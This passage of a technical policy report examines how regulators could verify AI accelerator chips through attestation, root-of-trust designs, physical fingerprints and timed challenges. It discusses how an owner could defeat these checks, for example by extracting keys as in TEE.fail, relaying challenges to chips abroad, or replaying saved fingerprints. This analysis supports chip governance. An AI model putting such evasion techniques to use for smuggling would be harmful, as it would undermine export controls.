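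Finally, preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it. At $30,000 each, destroying a sample of 294 would cost the owner nearly $9 million, and imaging that many would take an impossible amount of microscope time. Suppose the verifier can dissect only five chips, chosen at random. The five will include a false chip about 5% of the time if 1% of the owner's chips are false, and 97% of the time if half are. Dissection is therefore a poor way to find a few swapped units but a reasonable way to find tampering at the factory, because an attacker who alters the master pattern for one layer alters every chip printed from it. A clean result applies to the surviving chips only if they came from the same production run as the dissected ones, and the verifier needs some other check to establish that.

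## Attestation: how a chip proves its identity and firmware with signatures

Inspectors can dissect a few chips and seal some servers, but they cannot examine 10,000 chips every day. Attestation can cover all of them without anyone opening a server, because each chip signs a report about itself that the verifier can check over a network. Nvidia is making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers abroad, and says the software already collects such reports daily from the chips that support it. The main difficulty is working out what a valid signature proves about the chip in the rack.

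Nvidia added attestation to its GPUs, starting with the H100, for a different purpose. It is part of confidential computing, a mode that lets a customer rent a chip in somebody else's data centre while keeping data hidden from the operator. Attestation gives the customer evidence, before sending any data, that a genuine chip with approved firmware will receive it. Nvidia has published only an outline of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents.

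### One attestation on an H100

Attestation reportedly starts at the factory, which burns a unique secret called the device identity key into fuses on each die. Only one small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.

When the chip powers up, it first runs code built permanently into its silicon. Each stage of start-up then checks Nvidia's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it, a procedure called secure boot. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip also checks the first piece of firmware. Some later firmware comes from the server's disk, where the owner can edit it, but the chip will not run an edited file because it no longer matches its signature. The permanent code and the key fused into the chip form its root of trust, because every later check depends on them.

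Secure boot keeps unapproved firmware from running, but a remote verifier cannot tell which approved version is in use. The chip therefore derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the fused secret and hashes of its firmware. Different firmware would produce a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation public key, and the attestation private key signs the reports.

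The verifier first collects five certificates, each used to verify the one below it. From the top, they belong to Nvidia's root authority, the chip model, the authority that certifies individual devices, the device and the attestation key. The chip supplies the last two, and the driver (the software through which the server controls the chip) supplies the other three. Anyone can create and sign their own root certificate, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses one obtained in advance.

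The verifier then asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results its attestation software can return, shows that this exchange has its own nonce. Without it, an owner could replay a reply from before the revocation.

The verifier then sends a fresh nonce, and the chip returns a signed report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data identifying the firmware and driver versions. Each record contains the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The verifier checks the signature against the attestation certificate and confirms that the nonce matches the one it sent.

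The verifier needs reference values to compare with the hashes in the chip's report. Nvidia publishes signed files of the values that each approved firmware or driver version should produce. The verifier downloads one file for the firmware stored on the board and another for the driver release, checks their signatures through a separate chain of certificates, and compares them with the report record by record. The chip fails if any record doesn't match. The final result also includes the chip's model and a unique identifier, and shows whether secure boot is on and whether debugging access is off.

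Reference measurements must be kept up to date, or genuine chips can fail attestation. Nvidia warned customers about one such case in an advisory on memory repairs. During diagnostics, a repair procedure can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by burning fuses. The chip still works normally, but its measurements change, and with certain older drivers it fails attestation. Installing a newer driver solves the problem. An owner who had tampered with chips could blame the failures on such repairs, so the verifier would need to see repair records or require the newer driver before drawing any conclusion.

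### What changed in later generations

The procedure is the same for a single chip of the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* refers readers to the instructions for Hopper, the H100's generation. The larger change is that Blackwell can encrypt the direct links between GPUs, which Hopper left unencrypted for speed.

This protection slows the chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the effect on a server with eight B200 chips. Confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when the chips were running a trained model with well-configured software, and by 10 to 13% when all eight were training one. If a regime required confidential computing during training, an operator with 10,000 chips might lose the equivalent of more than 1,000 chips' work.

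A regime may be able to avoid that drawback, because checking a chip's identity does not require hiding the customer's data. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a conference talk on extending attestation to other modes, including Fleet Intelligence and "out-of-band" attestation, which does not go through the server's main operating system. Out-of-band attestation would suit a verifier who distrusts the owner's software. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. It can monitor the temperature and workload of an H100 but cannot attest it.

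An H100 therefore still depends on another chip, as in the older arrangement. *C8s* (2026) explains that a GPU can use confidential computing only when paired with a server processor (CPU) that also supports it, and that the CPU is the trust anchor for the pair. Vera Rubin extends this arrangement to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia says its third generation of confidential computing covers the whole rack. The verifier then has to establish that each of the dozens of processors and switches is genuine and that they belong together.

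### The standards underneath

Most of these mechanisms follow public standards, so a verifier would not need an entirely different system for every maker. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages one device uses to request another's certificates and signed measurements. In the H100's confidential mode, SPDM also establishes the secret from which the driver and the chip derive their encryption keys. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes SPDM attestation for the company's network cards and switches. A regime that limits connections between chips could use this attestation to check the firmware of the equipment that connects them.

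The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a method for deriving keys from firmware. Let s₀ be the chip's fused secret, f₁ and f₂ the first two pieces of firmware, H a hash function and F a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The chip computes

s₁ = F(s₀, H(f₁)), then s₂ = F(s₁, H(f₂)),

and locks each secret away before running the firmware that should not see it. Suppose an owner replaces f₁ with an altered version. The chip will derive a different s₁ and a different s₂, and the altered firmware can't calculate the original values because s₀ is already out of reach. It therefore cannot sign with the key that belonged to the approved firmware. The H100's attestation key follows this pattern. In another Nvidia device, the BlueField-3 network processor, the firmware hashes also appear inside the certificates, according to Nvidia. The industry body behind DICE is still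 revising it, and put a new draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) out for public review in July.

DICE can establish which firmware started, but not whether that firmware is secure. If an approved version has a flaw that lets an attacker take control after start-up, the chip continues to pass because the firmware's hash stays the same. The verifier can fix this by no longer accepting the flawed version, but only after someone finds the flaw.

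The third standard, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), divides attestation among several roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. An endorser vouches for the device's keys, and a reference value provider publishes the expected measurements. The verifier uses the endorsement and the reference values to judge the evidence, and the relying party decides how to act on the result. In a chip regime, the relying party would be the regulator or treaty body.

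A regulator relying on Fleet Intelligence does little of the verification work itself. Nvidia endorses the keys and publishes the reference values, and its service checks the evidence and returns a pass or a fail. The regulator could check the evidence itself with Nvidia's open-source attestation tools, but it would still depend on the company's endorsements and reference values. Formats for exchanging reference values between companies are unfinished. The main one, CoRIM, was still a draft in 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

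A regulator running its own verifier should also record why a report failed. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a verifier that does this on an emulated security chip. It accepted a good report, marked one with a changed measurement as "contested" and a replayed one as "expired". An expired report may only mean that a network connection failed, but a contested one is evidence of a different configuration. A regulator that counted both as failures would make many needless accusations.

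### Caliptra and OpenTitan

The H100's root of trust is largely secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge. Two open-source projects have published complete designs for a root of trust. Microsoft says it established Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022, as a block that designers can build into a larger data-centre chip. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, released version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025. OpenTitan is developed by a group of partners including Google and the British non-profit lowRISC. Google announced in March 2026 that the first OpenTitan chip in production, made by Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). lowRISC expected OpenTitan to reach Google's data centres later that year (*OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment*).

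Caliptra has a deliberately narrow job. It stores measurements of the firmware and settings, which the rest of the chip sends it, and signs reports with a key derived through DICE. Its designers wanted companies to adopt the published code unchanged, so that an expert who has studied it once knows what to expect in every chip that uses it. One threat listed in the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is that the surrounding chip might send false measurements, which Caliptra would then sign.

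A published design is useful only if the finished chip matches it, and inspectors can't image a whole accelerator in enough detail to check. Caliptra, the root of trust, is much smaller. Microsoft puts it at about 1.64 million logic gates, in the same range as the 28-nanometre test chip that the Bochum team photographed in 36 hours. A laboratory might therefore examine Caliptra in a sacrificed chip within days, though newer chips have finer features and lookalike cells would still be a problem. Inspectors could start from Caliptra's openly available design, but they wouldn't have the maker's final layout.

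Open designs also give outside testers more to work with. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how a German security laboratory tested OpenTitan chips, assuming a strong attacker. The tests led to several hardening measures before the chip went into Chromebooks. That is encouraging, but the tests found weaknesses in a project that had been open to public scrutiny for years, so a closed design that nobody outside the company has examined deserves less confidence.

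### What a pass proves, and what it leaves open

If an H100 passes every check, the verifier knows that the report was signed after the verifier chose the nonce, that the attestation key used to sign it was certified with a key Nvidia issued to a genuine H100, and that the signed measurements match values Nvidia approves.

Attestation is strong evidence against relabelling, because an older chip with an H100 label has no H100 certificate. It also distinguishes individual units far better than a printed serial number does. A company that trucks the same 5,000 chips between two sites cannot produce 10,000 different identity keys, so a verifier who records the keys will notice the shortage even if every visit is announced.

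A valid signature does not prove that the key is still inside the chip. Like Caliptra's specification, Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the package and probe the circuits from their threat model. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip, which is reassuring when the adversary is a reseller. A state, however, could accept ruining some chips to learn how. Each extracted identity key would let its owner impersonate only one chip, but stealing the key Nvidia uses to certify devices would be far more useful, because the thief could certify any number of devices that do not exist.

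The attestation report also doesn't show where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's method does not address physical location. This matters for export controls, because an owner who has shipped the declared chips to another country could still pass by relaying the verifier's challenges to them.

GPU attestation relies on CPUs that have themselves proved vulnerable. In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the attestation key from a fully updated Intel system, even though the key is supposed to stay in protected hardware. They then passed Nvidia's attestation using a report from a different computer, while the actual work ran without protection. AMD's processors were also affected, and SecurityWeek reported that both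 companies replied that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access.

This work broke the link between a genuine GPU report and the machine presenting it, but the GPU's own key did not leak. The hardware has changed little since. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processor families. The newest is Xeon 6, which includes the processor in the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested. Services that rely on these processors have instead begun checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places.

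Those workarounds suit a customer who trusts the data centre's owner to guard the building. Under a chip regime, the owner is the main suspect. The makers are entitled to decide which attacks their products should resist, but a regime can't rely on a guarantee that doesn't cover attacks by the owner.

### What the measurements leave out

Passing attestation vouches only for what the chip measured. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports modifying the driver's core code and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explains that the GPU's report covers the firmware on the board, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. Checking the driver requires attestation of the CPU. If a regime relied on the driver to enforce a speed limit, an owner could remove the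 limit without affecting the GPU's report.

Other settings are even harder to account for. A hash does not reveal its inputs, so the verifier cannot tell from the 64 records alone which settings they cover. Inspecting the settings directly does not help much either. Gu and colleagues found this when they scanned the H100's control registers, the addresses through which software reads and changes the chip's settings. They read the whole 16-megabyte range four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode.

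| Result of reading an address | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 addresses) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Roughly 333,000 addresses returned a value in ordinary mode, but nearly every address returned zero in confidential mode. An outsider cannot tell whether a zero indicates a hidden register or an address with no register. Nvidia hides registers to stop a data centre operator from reading or changing settings while a customer's data is on the chip. This also prevents an outside verifier from independently checking those settings in the mode for which Nvidia designed its attestation. There is no public documentation for the 1,042 exposed registers, so Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain what they do and why they need to stay accessible.

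It is uncertain which processor inside the chip performs attestation. Nvidia named one in a talk and a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues reasonably say that this makes no difference to a customer who trusts everything inside the chip. It matters more to a treaty partner who wants to know which circuits to examine for tampering.

### Dependence on the chip maker

The chip's maker has more influence over the attestation result than anyone else, including the verifier. The verifier relies on four things to judge a report and supplies only one of them, the nonce.

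| What the verifier checks | What it relies on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chip is genuine | Root certificate | Nvidia |
| Whether a certificate is still valid | Online revocation service | Nvidia |
| Whether the report is new | Nonce | Verifier |
| Whether firmware and settings are approved | Reference measurements | Nvidia |

Attestation still requires the verifier to trust the chip's maker, so in Sokolov's words it "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". A dishonest maker could certify a key held in software, approve firmware with a hidden function or build a chip that reports the wrong hash. A government order or a corrupt employee could lead an honest maker to do some of the same things. The verifier would see no mismatch, because what it checks against comes from the same company.

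For US export controls, this dependence on the manufacturer is probably acceptable. Nvidia is subject to American law and would risk a great deal by helping smugglers, although it also earns money from each chip it sells. Under a US-China treaty, China would have to accept an American company's word about American data centres, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Better cryptography will not solve this, because the disagreement is over who should hold the keys.

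### What a regime could add

A regime could begin by issuing its own certificates. After examining a chip and its surroundings, inspectors could have the chip sign a nonce, record its public identity key, and sign a certificate linking that key to the serial number, site and date. The verifier would then accept only chips with both Nvidia's certificate and the regime's. A thief who stole Nvidia's certifying key could no longer invent extra chips, because the invented chips' keys would be missing from the regime's list. Such a list would resemble the lists of approved processors that followed TEE.fail. The regime's certificates would not help if somebody had copied the chip's key before the inspection, or if a relay had connected the inspectors to a different chip.

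A regime that tracks chips should tie the certificate to an identity that stays the same when the chip is sold. Caliptra lets a new owner renew part of a chip's identity so that the previous owner's keys no longer matter, which is sensible for a company buying used equipment. A tracking regime would instead have to use the permanent identity that the maker provides.

The regime could also approve firmware itself. It would need the source code and a way to compile it into exactly the file the chip runs, to calculate the hashes without relying on the maker's figures. The forum user asked whether outsiders could reproduce Nvidia's measurements, and the reply did not give a method. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra supports a stronger arrangement in which firmware needs two signatures of equal weight. The second signature is meant for the platform's owner, but a regime could require it to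 come from an inspector. The inspector would then have to approve urgent security updates quickly, or leave thousands of chips running firmware with a known flaw.

Another option is to require signatures from two independent keys. Suppose an owner has a 5% chance of obtaining each key. If the two risks are independent, the chance of obtaining both is 0.25%. If one company issues both keys, a single leak or government order might expose them together, so the second adds very little protection. Nvidia's systems already contain several components that sign their own measurements, but Nvidia provides the certificates for all of them, so their keys are not independent.

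A security chip from another company, perhaps one based on OpenTitan, would be more independent but easier to attack. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled person with physical access can bypass a separate security chip by interfering with its connections, and that a root of trust inside the main chip is considerably harder to defeat. A separate chip also identifies the board it sits on, not the accelerator beside it. Putting both keys inside the accelerator would be better, but the maker would have to agree to build in a rival's circuit, and this wouldn't help with chips already in service.

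Finally, a regime could require reports that tie each accelerator to its host server. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and combines the two verdicts in one signed result. The two sets of evidence are independent, so the combined result does not prove that they came from the same machine. Proving this would require some secret or connection that only components of the same machine share.

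*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a way to check that two programs running in a CPU's protected environment are on the same machine. Programs on the same machine derive the same key from the hardware, so one can decrypt a nonce that the other encrypted. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. The method would catch a relay that only forwards messages, but it is unlikely to stop an owner who can extract keys from the protected environment, which TEE.fail showed to be cheap.

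The accelerators' own connections may provide better evidence. Nvidia's list of results includes an optional field for the links between a GPU and the switches that connect it to neighbouring GPUs. A verifier could check that eight GPUs declared to be in one server all report the same switches, and that the switches also pass attestation. To substitute one chip, an owner would then have to make the whole group's reports match or relay the requests to another complete group. But Nertney and Gilson say the industry has not yet solved the problem of binding separate components together to prevent relays and substitution.

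## Recognising a chip by its physical variations

Attestation identifies a key, and someone who extracts the key can use it without the chip. A chip's manufacturing flaws are much harder to move to another chip, so a verifier could try to identify the chip by measuring them.

No factory can make two chips exactly alike. The features that vary at random include the sizes of transistors, capacitors and resistors, according to *Towards Implementation of Robust and Low-Cost Security Primitives for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2018). These variations slightly change how fast signals travel, and the effects can be large enough for ordinary users to notice. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) compared GPUs of the same model within each of five large computing centres and found that performance varied by 8% on average, with some chips up to 1.5 times slower than the median. The variation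 is growing as transistors shrink, according to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), and this could make chips easier to tell apart.

Makers add another difference when they disable some of a chip's compute units. Nvidia's L40, a data-centre GPU, has 142 of its 144 units enabled, as Alpay and Başaran (2026) explain in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, and the disabled pair can differ from chip to chip. There are at most 10,296 possible pairs, so many L40s in a large fleet would have the same pair disabled. A verifier would also need the random variation to identify each chip.

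### Enrolment, distance and threshold

In a step called enrolment, the verifier measures the chip while it is in trusted hands, ideally at the factory. Later the verifier repeats the measurement, calculates the distance between the two results, and accepts the chip if the distance is within a set threshold. The distance is rarely zero, because temperature and other work on the chip can affect the readings.

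Suppose a fingerprint consists of four memory delays, in clock cycles, and the distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the four differences. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measurement | Four delays | Distance from enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A at enrolment | 250, 262, 281, 270 | |
| Chip A a month later | 253, 260, 284, 268 | 10 |
| Chip B under A's serial number | 257, 255, 276, 276 | 25 |

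A threshold of 16 would give the right answer for both chips, but across many chips the distances overlap. Suppose that distances between repeat measurements of the same chip average 10, with a standard deviation of 3, that distances between different chips average 25, with a standard deviation of 5, and that both follow a bell curve. The next table applies three thresholds to 10,000 declared chips, of which 100 are false.

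| Threshold | False alarm rate | False accept rate | Correct chips flagged | False chips passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15.9% | 0.8% | 1,571 of 9,900 | 1 of 100 |
| 16 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 225 of 9,900 | 4 of 100 |
| 19 | 0.13% | 11.5% | 13 of 9,900 | 12 of 100 |

Raising the threshold from 13 to 19 avoids flagging more than 1,500 correct chips but lets about 11 more false ones through. The lower threshold makes sense only if the verifier has a cheap second check for flagged chips. Taking more readings per chip could reduce both error rates but would make the test longer.

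An owner who wants to deceive the verifier would look for a substitute that closely resembles chip A. Suppose one chip in 10,000 is similar enough to pass as chip A. An owner with 10,000 other chips has a 63% chance of having at least one that would pass, and can find it by measuring them all. The false accept rate therefore has to be far lower than it would if the owner picked substitutes at random.

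Most published tests instead measure how often software picks the right chip as the closest match among those enrolled. The software always finds a closest match, even for a chip that nobody enrolled. High accuracy on this task shows that fingerprints carry information about a chip's identity, but a regime would still need a threshold for accepting a match and the two error rates at that threshold.

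### Circuits built for the purpose

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on manufacturing variation. Researchers proposed the first silicon versions around 2002. In the most flexible kind, the verifier sends a challenge and the chip returns a response that depends on the challenge and the chip's own variations. During enrolment, the verifier records the chip's responses to many challenges, and later uses each challenge only once, like a nonce.

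In an arbiter PUF, two signals start down parallel paths at the same moment, and a circuit at the far end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which arrives first. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals continue straight or swap paths at one stage. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges, far too many for an owner to record all the responses.

Unfortunately, the owner doesn't have to record them. Each stage adds a fixed amount to the difference between the two arrival times, and the challenge decides whether that amount counts as positive or negative. The total difference is

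D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + w₆₅,

and its sign determines the response. Anyone can calculate the x values, each +1 or −1, from the challenge. The w values come from the chip's flaws, and there are only 65 of them. An owner who observes enough responses can estimate the w values by machine learning and predict the rest.

*PA-PUF* (2022) reports that researchers have successfully modelled nearly all PUFs based on signal delays. Designers have responded by combining the outputs of several arbiter chains, which makes a PUF harder to model, but modelling still works up to a certain number of chains. Researchers are still trying to establish which designs are safe, most recently in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026). A PUF may be unclonable in the sense that nobody can make a second chip with the same flaws, but a remote verifier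 sees only its responses, which software may be able to imitate.

A simpler kind of PUF uses SRAM, the fast on-chip memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1. Small manufacturing differences make some cells settle at the same value almost every time, while others settle almost at random. During enrolment, engineers power up the memory several times to find the stable cells.

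Even stable cells sometimes flip, so the chip needs error correction before it can use them as a secret key. A simple method stores each bit of the key across 15 cells and takes a majority vote, so a bit is wrong only if at least eight of its cells are. If each cell has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 128-bit key fails about once in 43,000 attempts. If ageing transistors doubled that error rate to 10%, the key would fail about once in 230 attempts. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, the expected number of false alarms per round would rise from less than one to about 43. The designer therefore has to allow for the error rate at the end of the chip's life, which is difficult to measure when the chip is new.

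An SRAM PUF can replace a fused key and avoids storing the secret permanently on the chip, but a verifier cannot count on existing hardware having one. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, searched ordinary processors for memory they could read before anything overwrote it. They found enough in an older Nvidia graphics card, the GTX 295, but none in a newer GPU or in the AMD processor they studied most closely.

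### Measuring an ordinary GPU

For accelerators already in service, the practical option is software that measures normal operation. Some of these measurements identify only the chip's model, not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic, which are the same on all GPUs of one model but differ between models. This could expose an older chip declared as a newer model, but not a single chip declared at two sites.

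*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, published in June 2026, proposes a method for identifying both a GPU's model and the individual chip. It is meant for customers who rent a GPU and can run programs on it but have no special access. The method relies on differences in how long data takes to travel from memory to the GPU's compute units through a network on the chip. The delay depends on which part of memory the data comes from and where the compute unit sits.

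The test program runs on every compute unit but lets only one at a time read memory, so the units do not slow each other down. Each read gives the address of the next, which prevents the chip from doing several at once. The program times a long chain of reads and calculates the average delay. It repeats this for each unit and memory region to produce a table of delays, called the latency map. The program then summarises the results and puts hashes of the summary, the program and its settings into a certificate, which a verifier can check without a GPU.

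To test stability, the experimenters ran an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots of its map. The median variation in a unit's delay was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, and every snapshot correlated with the first at more than 0.9997. The map was very stable, but the test covered only one session on one card, at a median temperature of 62°C.

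The study also looked for patterns that distinguish chip models. To do this, the program bypassed the cache to find which part of memory each unit could reach fastest, and software then divided the units into two groups with contrasting delays.

| Chip | Compute units | Pattern | Extra delay across the divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One shared memory area, no clear groups | None found |
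| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74, one on each of its two dies | 30 cycles |

The B200's divide is easy to see, since reads took about 278 cycles within a die and about 308 to the other die. The study reports this difference as 342 times its noise level, although it measured that noise on the RTX 5090. The three patterns are clearly different, but each comes from a single chip, and the chips are from different generations. Two models built on the same die would be harder to tell apart. The H200 uses essentially the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so the division into two groups would probably not distinguish them.

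The study also checked the B200's location by timing signals from internet measurement points. The combined timings from 168 of these points placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

The study's boldest result is that software matched 358 sets of delays to the right chip with 100% accuracy, even after the experimenters removed differences in overall speed. But each set described one compute unit, and all 358 came from just two chips, an RTX 5090 with 170 units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. These are different products, which a verifier could tell apart by counting the units. The experiment therefore does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. The study acknowledges this and cites two earlier papers for that stronger claim, but those papers are mainly about spying on other programs through a GPU.

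### Tests on chips of the same model

Better evidence comes from research on web privacy, where GPU recognition matters because it lets a website track visitors without cookies. *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5* (2015) reported encouraging signs from nine identical desktop computers. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) reported on 88 devices in nine groups of similar hardware. Its web page gave the GPU a set of drawing tasks and made one part of the GPU do a slow calculation, so that the total time depended on that part's speed. Repeating the test for different parts produced a fingerprint.

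Laor and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the software was recognising something else about each computer. When they swapped the processors of two machines, including the built-in graphics, each fingerprint moved with its processor. Swapping the hard drives instead did not move the fingerprints.

Later methods record the outcome of a race between threads (parallel strands of a program) instead of timing the GPU. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren) had many threads compete for a lock and recorded the order in which they got it. On six identical computers with GTX 1650 graphics cards, this was 16 times faster than the drawing method and about 1.5 times as accurate. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) had threads race to increase a shared counter, and picked the right device from a pool of 500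 with 70% accuracy.

The best test on AI accelerators so far adapts that race. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) rented 24 H200s and ran the test ten times on each chip for each of two seeds, a total of 480 runs. A seed is a number that sets which threads compete and how long each waits, so changing it changes the fingerprint. For each chip and seed, they enrolled eight runs and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run (95% confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5%) and 100% of the time using the better match of the two runs (98.5 to 100%).

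Alpay, who also worked on the topology certificate, applied the latency map to two L40s with Başaran. The chips' average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and software told the chips apart every time. However, the cards had different host computers and driver versions, and nobody swapped them between hosts to check that the fingerprint followed the chip. Alpay and Başaran caution that two chips are too few to show how fingerprints vary across a population.

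The table gives the main results for chips of the same model, using the most accurate timing method for the first two rows.

| Chip | Number tested | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 95.8% | 10% |
| Nvidia L40 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Nvidia H200, one run | 24 | 98.8% | 4.2% |
| Nvidia H200, better of two runs | 24 | 100% | 4.2% |

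These results make it very likely that GPUs of one model have measurable differences, but they do not show that thousands of identical chips all have distinct fingerprints. A verifier could confuse 276 different pairs among 24 chips, and about 50 million among 10,000. Laor and colleagues found identification much harder in a large population when they tested 2,550 volunteers' devices of many kinds. With ten sets of measurements enrolled per device, their software picked the right device only 9% of the time. That is far better than the 0.05% expected from guessing, but too unreliable to justify an accusation. A regulator would have better access to the chip than a web page does, so a verification regime could probably achieve a higher success rate.

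### What could change a fingerprint

Restarting a computer may change its fingerprint. After Laor and colleagues trained their software on a group of computers and rebooted them, its accuracy fell to 50.3%. Some fingerprints stayed the same, while others changed considerably with every restart. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether H200 fingerprints survive a restart or being moved to another site.

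Temperature and workload also need more testing. Laor and colleagues found no effect between 26.4 and 37°C, but the RTX 5090 in the six-hour run was far hotter than that. Alpay and Başaran kept an L40 fully loaded for an hour, and each compute unit's average delay barely changed, but the finer details of the delays did. Software trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual compute units from their delays was right 99.2% of the time on the idle chip but only 8.5% under load. Training it on measurements taken under load brought accuracy back to 91.4%. A verifier would therefore have to specify the chip's workload during the test, or enrol the chip under several workloads.

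Nobody has published a test covering the years that an accelerator stays in service. Laor and colleagues followed 21 identical computers for 24 days and saw a slight decline in accuracy with one browser and none with another. If ageing is gradual, the verifier could manage it by updating the enrolled fingerprint after each successful check. But an owner might then be able to shift the record little by little towards a different chip, so the verifier should keep the original measurement and limit how far the record can move from it.

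Software updates can suddenly make identification less accurate. In Laor and colleagues' tests, accuracy was about 90% on the version of the Chrome browser used for training and on closely related versions, but about 60% on the next major version. Training on several versions restored it to about 90%. A new GPU driver or firmware release might have a similar effect, so the verifier would need to test each release on chips it trusts before owners install it.

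Repairs are harder to handle because they can change the chip itself. The memory repairs that can disrupt attestation could also alter the latency map, in which case the verifier would have to enrol the chip again. Before accepting a new fingerprint, the verifier should ask for other evidence that it is the same chip, such as a report signed with its original attestation key.

### When the owner runs the test

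All these methods have a more basic weakness in a chip regime because the program runs on the owner's computers. A latency map is a fixed table of numbers, so an owner could measure a chip, ship it abroad and send the verifier the saved table whenever a check is due. The hashes in a topology certificate would reveal later changes to the summary, but they do not prove that a GPU produced it.

A chip standing in for the enrolled one would have a different map, and the topology-certificate study argues that its fingerprint therefore defeats relays. However, the host computer can send a copy of the enrolled chip's map instead. The study limits its guarantee to cooperative hosts, and a regime cannot assume that a suspected smuggler will cooperate.

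Tee and Happel's seeds are a better defence, because a saved answer to one seed is no use for another, but they make enrolment slower. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so eight runs per seed take 23 seconds. The verifier would need 1,825 seeds to check a chip daily for five years with a new seed each time, and enrolling them would take nearly 12 hours per chip before it left the factory.

Seeds also do not prevent the kind of imitation that defeated arbiter PUFs. Alpay and Başaran measured 36,352 delays on an L40, one for each combination of 142 units and 256 memory locations, and found that a formula with about 800 fitted numbers explained 98% of the variation. If the outcome of a race depended mainly on such delays, an owner might simulate it. The simulation may fail in practice, because the order of a close race is harder to predict than an average delay. Tee and Happel leave the question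 open and expect answering it to take several rounds of attack and redesign.

Another suggestion is to develop many different tests and keep some in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to imitate the expected results of the known tests might still face an unfamiliar one. This would work only if the verifier had run the secret tests at enrolment, before the owner received the chip.

The verifier can avoid much of this difficulty by taking the measurement itself. Inspectors could remove a random sample of accelerators from the racks and test them in their own server, with the same driver and workload used at enrolment. The owner would then control neither the program nor the reply, and the measurement would add only seconds to removing and refitting each accelerator. Inspectors would have to load approved firmware first, because altered firmware on the chip could still falsify the results.

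## Timed challenges to memory, speed and distance

An owner can replay a saved fingerprint because the correct answer never changes. In a timed challenge, the verifier sends an unpredictable task, starts a clock, and accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives before a deadline that other hardware should miss. The chip needs no secret key, and its maker does not have to cooperate. Timed challenges could therefore work on chips already in use and between countries that distrust each other's chip makers.

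### What a deadline can prove

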